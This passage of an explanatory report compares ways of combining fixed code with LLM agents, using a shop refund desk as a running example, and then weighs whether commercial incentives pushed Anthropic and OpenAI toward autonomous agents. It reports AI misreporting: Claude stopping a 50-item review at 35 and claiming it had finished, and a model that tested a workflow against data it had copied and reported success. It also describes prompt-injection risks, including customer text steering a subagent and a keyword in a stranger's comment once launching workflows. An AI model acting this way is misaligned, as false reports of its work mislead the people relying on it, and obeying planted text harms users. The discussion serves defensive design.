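else if label == "unclear":
    finding = agent("Find out what this customer needs.",
                    context = [message, order],
                    tools   = [list_past_orders, track_parcel],
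                    limit   = 6 tool calls,
                    answers = ["refund", "wait for parcel", "ask staff"])

    if finding == "refund" and order.age_in_days <= 30 and order.price <= 100:
        pay_refund(order)
        outcome = "refund approved"
    else if finding == "wait for parcel":
        outcome = "parcel due on " + delivery_date(order)
    else:
        send_to_person(message, order)
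        outcome = "a member of staff will answer"
```

The agent chooses how to investigate, but it can't pay anyone because its tools only read data. If its answer isn't on the list, the system sends the message to staff. For the kettle, the agent would track the parcel and answer "wait for parcel". The developer can test this branch without a model by replacing the agent with each of the three answers in turn. Handling a message takes at most nine model calls: one to sort it, up to seven in the agent and one to write the reply.

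Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that developers should build most agents this way, with ordinary code controlling every loop and branch. In their example, a system must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model controlling the loop may fetch the first page twice or skip the fifth, while three lines of code visit each page exactly once. For an open-ended job, such as looking for security problems in a program, the model chooses each action inside a loop, and code limits the number of steps and checks when to stop. Each model call receives the steps that led to it and short summaries of finished branches, so the context doesn't grow with every step.

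They tested the idea on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer screen, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps per task. On tasks that involved several applications, their agent succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 60.2% on the benchmark's public leaderboard for the same model with up to 100 steps. Their agent also did better on web browser tasks (93.5% against 78.5%) and operating system tasks (100% against 91.7%). However, it had an advantage because they had built it for these three areas.

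Qi and colleagues argue that no prompt or stronger model can guarantee that a model-run loop follows a procedure. They are right, but not every step needs a guarantee. The shop needs one for its refund limit, but it hardly matters whether the agent tracks the parcel before or after listing past orders. Qi and colleagues also exempt exploratory work with no known structure, such as open-ended research.

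This combination is weakest where the fixed code and the open-ended step meet. If the sorting call labels the kettle message "refund", the code issues a refund and the agent never receives the message. Limiting the agent to fixed answers can also lose information. If it found three earlier complaints about overheating kettles, it could only answer "ask staff", without explaining why. The developer could let it attach a note, but then text that an attacker had planted in the message might also reach the staff.

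### An agent that calls fixed procedures as tools

The shop can also put the fixed part inside the agent. The developer gives the agent a single tool, `process_refund`, instead of separate tools for looking up an order and paying. The tool looks up the order, checks its age and price, makes sure the shop hasn't already refunded it, pays, and records the payment. The agent can handle the conversation in different ways, but each payment goes through the same steps in the same order. The laboratory tool that Adamidis and colleagues built works like this.

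Claude Code offers a version of this design. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that users can save a workflow as a command, which Claude can run with new inputs. In its example, a user asks Claude to run a saved workflow on three numbered bug reports, and Claude passes the numbers to the script as a list. A saved workflow runs every step in the script, even if a subagent does one badly, whereas the model may skip a step if the shop writes its returns procedure as a skill.

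However, nothing controls the order in which the agent calls the procedures. If the shop adds a second one, `send_replacement`, a customer with a broken lamp might get both a refund and a new lamp, even though each procedure has passed all its tests. Both procedures could check a shared record of what the shop has already given the customer, but the developer has to anticipate each bad combination. The agent might also call a procedure with the wrong order number.

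The developer also has to decide how large to make each procedure. `process_refund` can't return half the price of a scratched toaster, so a person or another tool would have to issue the partial refund, even when it's a reasonable compromise with the customer. Splitting the procedure into smaller tools gives the agent more freedom but brings back the risk that it will skip checks.

### A workflow that the model writes

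In late May 2026, Anthropic released "dynamic workflows" for Claude Code. They work in four steps:

1. The user describes a job and asks for a workflow, and Claude writes a script for it in the programming language JavaScript.
2. Claude Code shows the planned phases. Depending on the settings, it waits for the user's approval, and the user can read the whole script first.
3. Ordinary software runs the script in the background. The script can't open files or run commands itself. It starts subagents, passes results between them and determines what runs next.
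4. Each subagent does its part in its own context window. The results stay in the script, and only the final answer enters the main conversation.

Here is a simplified version of an example from Anthropic's documentation, which looks for missing login checks in a web application:

```
files  = agent("List every file that handles web requests.")

audits = for each file in files, in parallel:
             agent("Check this file for missing login checks.", file)

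return all audits that produced a result
```

This resembles the orchestrator-workers pattern, except that Claude also writes the code that hands out the subtasks.

Anthropic designed the feature to counter three failures that become more likely when Claude plans and does a long job in a single context window:

- **Stopping early.** Claude may check 35 of the 50 items in a security review and report that it has finished.
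- **Favouring its own results.** Claude tends to prefer its own findings when it has to judge them.
- **Drifting from the goal.** Over many turns, and especially after the harness summarises the context, Claude can lose details such as an instruction not to do something.

The script protects best against stopping early, because a loop over 50 items starts 50 subagents. To counter self-preference, the script can have a separate subagent try to refute each finding, but this subagent may run on the same model and share its blind spots. Drift should be less of a problem because each subagent has one narrow goal, as long as the script gives it every instruction it needs. Anthropic doesn't say how much each failure declined.

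In the main example from Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the programmer Jarred Sumner used dynamic workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic reports that hundreds of subagents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. The job took eleven days from the first change to the merge and produced about 750,000 lines of Rust, which passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests. The new version wasn't yet in production at the time of the announcement. The job was unusually suitable because few jobs have such thorough tests, and the script could keep sending subagents to fix whatever failed.

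Smaller models may write poor workflows. In *DynaFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B answer questions by writing JavaScript workflows for subagents. Without special training, it did worse on five of six benchmarks than when it answered directly. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, its score fell from 93% to 70%. The exception was HotpotQA, where the workflows gave it access to web search.

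The researchers then trained the model on workflows written by a stronger model, leaving the subagents unchanged. Its overall score with workflows rose from 76% to 88%, and it now matched or beat the untrained model's direct answers on all six benchmarks. Lost results were probably one cause of the early failures. Only 13% of the untrained model's scripts passed earlier results to later subagents with instructions to use them, compared with 98% after training. Li and colleagues also looked for scripts that stated an unsupported assumption as fact or steered a reviewer towards the expected answer. Anyone who reads a model-written script before approving it could look for the same faults.

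### Does each job need its own workflow?

Before dynamic workflows, developers could already write static workflows to coordinate several copies of Claude Code. Anthropic argues that static workflows tend to be generic because they have to cover every edge case, and that Claude Opus 4.8 is intelligent enough to write a workflow for the specific task.

Research on simpler tasks found little benefit from this kind of tailoring. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, compared one reusable workflow per benchmark with a method that writes a new workflow for every question. The two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other on four tests of reading, mathematics and programming. On the hardest mathematics test, the reusable workflow got 82.9% and the tailored ones 84.4%.

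Questions in a benchmark are much more alike than the jobs people give Claude Code, which range from translating a program to ranking 80 résumés. No single workflow could do both of those jobs well. But a shop that sorts complaints every night has tasks that are more alike, as in a benchmark, so it could reuse a script that worked instead of asking for a new one each time.

### Quarantine and cost

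Anthropic recommends a pattern called quarantine for jobs that involve text from strangers, such as sorting support messages or bug reports. The subagents that read this text aren't allowed to take powerful actions, and other subagents act on what they found. At the refund desk, one subagent could read the customer's message and return only an order number and a category. Another could pay refunds but would never see the message. A manipulative message might still trick the reading subagent into choosing the category "refund", but its instructions wouldn't reach the subagent that pays refunds. As in the map-reduce pattern, this works only if the reading subagent can't return free text.

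The protection also depends on Claude setting the permissions correctly when it writes the script. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji et al., 2026) tested how well twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, directed a team of subagents. No model scored above 50% for precise file permissions, meaning that on average the subagents opened fewer than half of the files they could access. The models were better at limiting tools. Eleven of the twelve gave a tool that can change data to a subagent that only needed to read in at most 8% of cases. The benchmark had no attackers, so it shows how often models grant unnecessary access but not how often someone could exploit it. For a job that handles money, a developer should probably set the permissions instead of letting Claude set them in the script.

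Typing the keyword "ultracode" tells Claude Code to write a workflow. In older versions, the keyword also worked in a comment on a proposed code change that the software relayed to Claude, so text from a stranger could start a workflow. Anthropic has since limited the keyword to prompts that users type themselves.

Anthropic warns that dynamic workflows can use far more tokens than a normal session. It says most coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers, and suggests trying a large job on a single folder first. Claude Code warns users when a run schedules more than 25 subagents or seems likely to exceed 1.5 million tokens, but it doesn't stop the run. Each run is limited to 1,000 subagents, and users can also set a token budget.

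### What survives when no developer wrote the workflow?

The refund workflow is predictable because a developer chose its paths, tested them and kept using the same code. A model-written workflow has only some of these advantages.

Someone can still read the script before it runs. But Anthropic recommends using dynamic workflows in "auto mode", in which Claude Code asks for approval only the first time a user launches a workflow. After that, new scripts can start without anyone reading them. A script of a few hundred lines would also take most users some time to check.

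Users can also rerun the script. Claude Code blocks it from using the current time or random numbers so that a relaunch makes the same calls. But the subagents are open-ended agents and may give different answers next time. If the script branches on an answer, the order of steps can also change.

The refund workflow's five unit tests are useful because the same code handles the next customer, but a newly written script has never run before. Testing yesterday's script helps only if today's is similar, and it may not be. In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave workflow-writing methods the same request several times and scored how similar the resulting workflows were, with 1 meaning an identical structure. ScoreFlow, which writes a workflow for each question, averaged 0.81 when the wording stayed the same and 0.73 when the researchers paraphrased it. AFlow, which searches for one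 workflow per type of task, scored 0.60 and 0.49 under the same conditions. Two different workflows can both be correct, but a developer who has checked one still has to check the other.

How well a script protects against prompt injection depends on when Claude writes it. A script written before Claude reads any outside content works like the code-then-execute pattern, so text planted by an attacker can't add steps to it. But if Claude first browses the web or reads a folder of customer messages to plan the job, an attacker's text may influence the script itself.

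Qi and colleagues have a more general objection to plans that models write. Such a plan is "still sampled", meaning that it comes from the same uncertain process as any other model output, and the software will execute a wrong plan exactly as written. The objection is fair, but people can at least check a written plan for mistakes before the work starts, whereas an ordinary agent loop has no complete plan to check.

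### Turning successful runs into fixed code

An agent that has solved the same problem fifty times usually repeats all the work to solve it again. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), by an employee of Microsoft Azure's networking division, describes a system that repairs faults in a cloud network and turns repeated solutions into code. The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month. Each new kind of incident goes first to an agent, which can read data freely but needs a person's approval before it changes anything.

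When a repair succeeds, software extracts a procedure from the record of the run. It lists the tool calls in order, identifies the conditions the agent acted on, and replaces details such as device names with blanks to fill in. The procedure can then move through three types of execution:

| Type | Who chooses the steps | Tokens per run | Share of runs after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model, within limits | 10,000–50,000 | About 25% |
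| Hybrid | Code, with model calls to interpret or classify | 1,000–5,000 | About 30% |
| Deterministic | Code | 0 | About 45% |

At launch, nearly every run was an agent run. To become a hybrid, a procedure needs at least ten successful runs, no safety violations, and the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs. To become deterministic, it needs at least 50 successful hybrid runs, 99% consistency in the model's classifications, and a code review by a person.

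Over the eight months, the cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total bill must have fallen by about 40% or more. The token counts make this plausible. Taking the middle of each range, the average run would use

0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 + 0.45 × 0 = 8,400 tokens

which is 72% less than the 30,000 of a typical agent run. Malik acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled comparison, so cheaper models or other changes may also have contributed.

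The system can also reverse a promotion. After a firmware update changed a command's output format, a deterministic procedure could no longer read the output. The system moved the procedure back to the hybrid type, where a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of successful runs.

That failure was easy to detect because the code stopped working. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have kept running with the wrong values until someone noticed. Malik argues that each promotion makes a procedure at least as safe as it was before, since fixed code is easier to reproduce and check. But fixed code also repeats any mistakes it contains, and ten successful runs in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

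*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test in a simulated set of phone apps. For each of three tasks, such as moving an alarm and switching off the others, a model read the records of 14 to 17 successful runs and wrote a workflow. Most steps were plain code. Where a step needed judgment, a model had to choose from a list, and the software rejected any other answer.

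The workflows solved all 30 new cases, and the original agent solved 29. A typical workflow run took 0.6 seconds instead of 46 and cost 98 times less. If C is the cost of recording the runs and writing the workflow, a the agent's cost per run and r the workflow's, the investment pays for itself after

C / (a − r)

runs. For a task that removed songs from a music library, C was $0.126, a was $0.0041 and r was zero, which gives 31 runs. The other two tasks needed 41 and 50. These figures leave out a developer's time for reviewing the code, which for a shop would probably cost much more than the tokens.

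With one recorded run per task, the alarm workflow solved only four of ten new cases and the song workflow solved two, because a single run can't show which details will change. With three runs per task, both workflows solved all ten. However, every request in the test also appeared in the full set of recorded runs, with different data, so the test doesn't show how the workflows handle new kinds of requests.

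Records can also leave out the most important rule. If every refund the agent has paid was under 60 dollars, its records don't show that the shop's limit is 100. In *TraceCompiler* (2026), García-Carrasco and colleagues describe a system that doesn't write a workflow if the records don't fully determine an action that can't be undone. Automatic checks also need care. In one of García-Carrasco's early experiments, the model copied the musicians from the records into its own program, tested the workflow against this copy, and reported that it worked.

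### Searching for a workflow automatically

Other systems write many candidate workflows and keep the best. In ADAS, an early example, a model searches for better workflows by writing them as code. AFlow starts with a workflow that is just a single model call. It then repeatedly picks an earlier workflow, has a model edit it, runs the new version on a set of test questions, and uses the score to guide the next edit.

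Running every candidate workflow uses many tokens. Wang and colleagues found that AFlow's searches on four benchmarks used between about a million and 100 million. The scores stopped improving early, and the five best workflows were almost equally good. Their method has the model predict how well a candidate will do and checks the prediction on 1% to 3% of the questions. It used up to 83% fewer tokens, and its workflows scored only 0.61% lower on average.

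*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a first workflow from the most common order of tool calls in records of past work, then searches for a better one by trying up to 30 revisions. On questions about finance, sports, travel and weather, the resulting workflows averaged 0.74 out of 1 for answer quality, compared with 0.63 for a ReAct agent and 0.62 for AFlow. Their scores varied 62% less between repeated runs than the agent's, but they took at least 24% longer to run than either alternative. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might gain less from the added structure.

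An automatic search can only optimise what its test measures. If a shop scored candidate workflows by how many customers they satisfied, the search might well settle on one that refunds everyone. The developer would have to include the cost of wrong refunds in the score, or keep the payment limit outside the part the search can edit.

### The four combinations compared

| Combination | Who writes the control flow | When the order becomes fixed | What people can check before a run |
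|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow with one open-ended step | Developer, except inside the step | Before launch, except inside the step | Every path around the step, and the step's tools, limits and allowed answers |
| Agent with fixed procedures as tools | Developer within each procedure, model between them | Before launch within each procedure, during the run between them | Each procedure separately, but not the order in which the agent calls them |
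| Model-written workflow | Model, for one job | After the request, before the subagents start | The script, by reading it, but there are no earlier test results unless it is a saved script |
| Successful runs turned into code | Software or a model, from records of an agent's runs | After enough successful runs, until a failure reopens it | The whole procedure, with tests based on earlier runs |

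## Did commercial pressure toward autonomy undercut the advice?

Anthropic and OpenAI earn more when customers use their models more, so commercial pressure could have led them to stop advising developers to start simple. It could also have led developers to stop following that advice. Both companies have launched a series of agent products since early 2025, but Anthropic was still publishing similar advice in October 2026. Among developers, most of the teams that researchers interviewed in 2025 used predefined steps.

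### Two years of agent products

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), by the engineers Gagan Bhat and Isabella He, describes how the company gradually took over more of the harness, the software around the model. In 2023, a developer sent Claude a prompt, got text back, and had to write any loop themselves. Claude Code came with a finished harness. Anthropic then released that harness as the Claude Agent SDK so that developers could build other kinds of agents. With Managed Agents, the developer defines the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the loop.

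OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), it offers to run agents for customers using the Codex harness, on infrastructure that can keep the agents running for days.

| Date | Company | Product | Who chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code (preview) | Model |
| By April 2025 | OpenAI | Agents SDK | Model or developer, depending on the code |
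| October 2025 | OpenAI | Agent Builder | Developer, on a visual canvas |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Cowork (preview), an agent for office work | Model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Managed Agents | Model |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Dynamic workflows | Model, in a script it writes first |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Agents API | Model |

Several of these products fit the original advice. Anthropic's 2024 article named coding as a promising job for agents, and Claude Code appeared two months later.

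Cowork is harder to judge by that advice. It reads files, navigates applications and carries out multi-step office tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging it with its ordinary chat application, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A user can now start with a simple question and go on to a long task in the same conversation without choosing between a workflow and an agent, because Anthropic has already made that choice.

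### The end of Agent Builder

Agent Builder, the only product in the table designed mainly for laying out steps in advance, was also the shortest-lived. OpenAI launched it on 6 October 2025. *Agent Builder*, its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, describes it as a visual canvas for building multi-step agent workflows. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would withdraw the product, and its *Deprecations* page gives 30 November as the shutdown date. *Tested* (Ganglani, 2026), a comparison of Agent Builder with the visual tool n8n, still gave that date two days before the shutdown was due.

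OpenAI dropped its visual canvas, but its instructions to customers suggest that it still supports workflows rather than replacing them with agents. In an update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), the company recommended the Agents SDK for workflows that "should continue as code" and Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature, for jobs that suit instructions in ordinary language. A developer can still fix every step in the SDK. OpenAI had also criticised visual graphs as cumbersome six months before it released the canvas, so dropping it was a return to its earlier view.

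The withdrawal did hurt some people who had chosen a workflow. One builder wrote in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that they had set up Agent Builder for several clients, with OpenAI hosting the software behind the clients' chat windows, and that moving this software to their own servers would make the work "economically unviable". A fixed workflow is predictable only as long as the platform it runs on exists. However, n8n's continued development suggests that people still want visual workflow tools.

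### What the product pages leave out

Anthropic hasn't withdrawn its 2024 advice, even if Ganglani has reported the editor's note on the article accurately. Anthropic's warning about the cost of dynamic workflows is consistent with that advice.

However, the advice is missing from some places where a developer would need it. Bhat and He's history goes from single model calls, which they call sufficient for jobs such as classifying a support ticket, to agents that run in a loop, and skips designs in which code calls the model several times in a fixed order. They write that building one's own loop makes sense for agents that need full customisation, but maintaining one became tedious for "more predictable and less complex" agentic work. They recommend Managed Agents to most organisations that would otherwise maintain a harness. In 2024, Anthropic had recommended workflows for predictable, well-defined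 tasks.

Bhat and He compare two ways of running an agent, so this isn't a direct contradiction. But a shop owner who read only their article would learn how to host a refund agent and might never ask whether the refund desk needs one.

Their customer stories similarly don't compare an agent with a fixed workflow for the same job. They do show that a hosted agent can be quick to build. Rakuten put specialist agents into use in several departments, each within about a week, and one engineer at the software company Sentry took weeks instead of months to build an agent that writes code fixes.

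Default settings can also weaken the advice. Anthropic turned dynamic workflows on by default for most of its paid plans, except Pro. A setting called "ultracode" raises the model's effort and lets Claude decide when a task needs a workflow. The 2024 article advised developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the result, but with ultracode, Claude decides whether to add it before there is any result to compare. Claude Code requires confirmation the first time, and administrators can turn the feature off.

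### How a longer run earns more

Most AI companies charge developers by the token, so they earn more from a task that uses more tokens. Suppose a company charges five dollars per million input tokens, and the refund workflow sends 3,000 tokens in its two model calls. Ignoring output, the company earns 1.5 cents per request. It earns 3.75 cents if the agent handles the late kettle in three model calls (7,500 tokens), and almost 25 cents if the agent uses all ten of its tool calls (49,500 tokens). Discounts for repeated context would reduce the difference. In Kumar's comparison of 19 tasks, the agent loop cost on average 2.4 times as much as the workflow, and most of that money would go to the model's supplier.

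In Morningstar's interview *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes says that as customers deploy more agents and the agents complete more steps, the cost of the extra tokens "flows into Anthropic". Rolfes thinks this revenue will probably recur, although customers haven't necessarily committed to it by contract.

A flat subscription creates the opposite incentive. Once a customer has paid for the month, every further step adds to the company's computing bill and brings in no revenue, unless the customer reaches a limit and upgrades. Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear.

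Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). That revenue came from metered use and subscriptions, and the total combines single calls, fixed workflows and agents, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic earns from long runs.

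Claude Code's revenue gives a rough lower limit on the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from agents. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to *Meet the father of Claude* by the investment site Inter Capital. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in roughly 13% of it. The actual share must be larger, because many other companies run their own agents on Claude. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, also reads the prospectus as showing that customers are moving beyond the plain model interface to Anthropic's own products.

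Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep usage high. Many of its customers pay by use and make no commitment beyond a year, while its own contracts for computing power run for years and require minimum payments (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). One investor put the computing commitments at $637 billion. If customers replaced their agents with cheaper workflows, Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe the minimum payments.

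### Why the incentive has limits

An AI company doesn't benefit from wasted tokens if the bill drives the customer away. The consultancy Forrester reports in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost. It expects Anthropic to focus in the near term on making Claude Code cheaper to run rather than more capable. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one over high bills would hurt its revenue.

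Anthropic also says in the prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. At that rate, customers would have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. Advertising this makes sense for a company that expects lower prices to bring in many more tasks, or that fears cheaper competitors, but not for one that only wants each task to use as much paid computing as possible.

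It's also unclear how much profit a longer agent run brings. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. That spending includes training new models, so the ratio doesn't show what Anthropic gains or loses when one agent makes ten extra calls.

### What developers built in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether developers kept their systems simple. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and six in pilot use. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

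| Finding | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows a predefined workflow | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team wrote its own code instead of using an outside framework | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| The system runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| It runs fewer than five | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the system's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
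| The team compared it with ordinary software or human work | 39% | Survey |

One of the 16 workflows prepares requests for medical insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and finally identifies risks. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

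The teams said they limited autonomy on purpose to keep their systems reliable and under control. Reliability was also the main difficulty in the survey, where 38% of respondents gave top priority to core technical performance, which includes reliability. Cost seems to have mattered less. The interviewed teams described the cost of running a model as negligible compared with the cost of the time it saved doctors, engineers and other experts.

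The teams' systems therefore mostly matched Anthropic's recommendations, including its advice to write simple code before adopting a framework. Frameworks were more common in the survey, where 61% of respondents used one. The match doesn't prove that the teams were following Anthropic, because a team worried about reliability could easily reach the same conclusions by itself.

They were much less careful about Anthropic's condition that complexity be added only when it demonstrably helps. Only 39% of the survey respondents had compared their system with a non-agentic alternative, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. Many may have chosen a simple design without knowing how much a simpler or more open-ended one would have changed the results.

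### How far the 2025 figures can be trusted

The 16 out of 20 figure probably overstates how many systems were fixed workflows in Anthropic's sense. The insurance system, for example, runs three stages in a fixed order, but an agent works independently within each stage. It is a workflow with open-ended steps, like the refund desk with a small agent for unclear messages. Pan and colleagues also count among the 16 some single agents that retrieve documents through tool calls.

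Pan and colleagues present the 68% figure as evidence of static workflows, but it is based on the number of steps between human interventions, which doesn't show who chose those steps. An agent could choose eight steps itself and then ask for approval, while a fixed workflow could run 20 steps overnight with nobody watching. Even if the 60 answers were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 80%.

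Pan and colleagues began with large technology companies in their own professional network and expanded from there, and company policy determined which teams could take part. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers distributed the survey through social media, an online course and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and respondents could skip any question. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also looked for systems that had reached users, so the sample can't show whether agents or workflows failed more often before launch.

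Another problem is that the interviews are dated. Ten of the teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3 as their models. Agent loops have since become much better at software repair, and a team that needed fixed steps for Opus 4.1 might not need them now.

Teams don't always redesign their systems when new models come out. One team ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break software built around the old model's behaviour. A company may therefore keep a fixed workflow long after it stops being necessary.

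### Fewer companies plan to skip human review

More recent surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were working toward allowing them within a year. In August, the figure was 56%.

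The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations with autonomous agents. The 56% is the share of this group who already allowed some unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes (32%), or were still building the systems to do so (24%). The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Failures after testing may be one reason for the caution. Among respondents whose organisations test their systems before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or other model-based feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers. But Plumb points out that the survey doesn't establish why attitudes changed.

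The two surveys may not establish a real change between July and August, because they had separate groups of respondents, who chose to take part. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb found a fall from 88% to 61% among these decision-makers alone, so their larger share in August doesn't explain the result.

The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, although OpenAI had announced in June that it would withdraw its Evals product. It is hard to believe that usage really changed that much in one month. More likely, the two groups came from rather different companies, which could also explain some of the fall in support for unreviewed changes.

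VentureBeat's survey question, like the step count in the 2025 study, is about supervision. The survey is therefore evidence of how far companies trust automated checks, but only weak evidence of whether they prefer workflows.

### Commercial pressure toward fixed steps

Some customers will pay for less autonomy, so commercial pressure can also favour workflows. Salesforce, which sells agents for sales and customer service, added scripted control to them because customers wanted consistent results.

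In *Why AI agents might not be right for you* (2026), a guest column for SiliconANGLE, Jason Bloomberg recommends ordinary deterministic software for jobs with one right answer, such as payroll. He would use agents where inputs keep changing and several answers may be acceptable, as in business forecasts or planning around the weather. He writes that companies unwilling to risk an occasional bad action shouldn't use agents at all. He offers arguments and examples rather than data, but payroll is a good test of the principle because employees expect their pay to be correct.

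Bloomberg also mentions "agent-washing", in which people call deterministic software an agent. In those cases, the fashion for autonomy changes the product's name but not its design. Most of the "agents in production" in the 2025 study followed predefined workflows, so a count of products sold as agents would exaggerate how much control companies have given to models.

### Pressure, better models or demand?

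AI companies moved toward more autonomous products. They may want to sell more tokens, their models may have become good enough to choose their own steps, or customers may have asked for agents. These reasons can all apply at once. A better model makes agents more useful, which increases demand and so gives the company a reason to build and promote more agent products.

Better models best explain the shift to agents in coding. The same simple loop got much better at software repair with each new model, and the improvement was obvious without marketing. The explanation is weaker for office work and customer service, where there is less evidence that agents beat workflows. On Kumar's retail tasks, for example, the two designs were nearly tied.

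Customer demand is real too. Claude Code's revenue more than doubled in about three months, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. But the revenue could reflect demand for a good programming tool rather than demand for autonomy. In the 2025 study, 83% of respondents who had evaluated alternatives preferred agents, but the alternatives were conventional software and human work, and most of the "agents" in the interviews were workflows. Demand among office workers may also be shallow so far, since users of Anthropic's business plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average (Rijo).

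The evidence for commercial pressure is mainly the incentive itself, along with defaults and product pages that favour agents. These would look much the same if Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely believed that agents had become the better choice for most customers. Different evidence could help to tell the explanations apart:

| Main reason | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | AI companies promote agents more to customers who pay by the token than to subscribers, including for jobs that a workflow does equally well |
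| Better models | Developers give the model more control soon after an upgrade, mainly on jobs where it wins a fair comparison |
| Customer demand | Companies that run models on their own hardware adopt agents as readily as those that buy tokens |

One team in the 2025 study is relevant to the last row. It was the only team that let its agent explore freely, and it had adapted an openly available model and ran it on the company's existing hardware because buying that much use from an AI company would have cost too much. No seller of tokens profited from that agent's long runs, and high prices may have discouraged other teams from doing the same. But this is only one team, and only three of the 20 used open models.

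A change in pricing would be a better test. If an AI company moved some customers from a flat subscription to metered use without changing the model, researchers could compare how it advised each group and set up the product for them before and after the move. Repeating the 2025 interviews with the same teams would help test the role of better models. If the teams had removed fixed steps after running their own comparisons, better models would probably be the reason. If they had switched to a hosted agent without comparing it with their old workflow, marketing or convenience would be a more likely reason.
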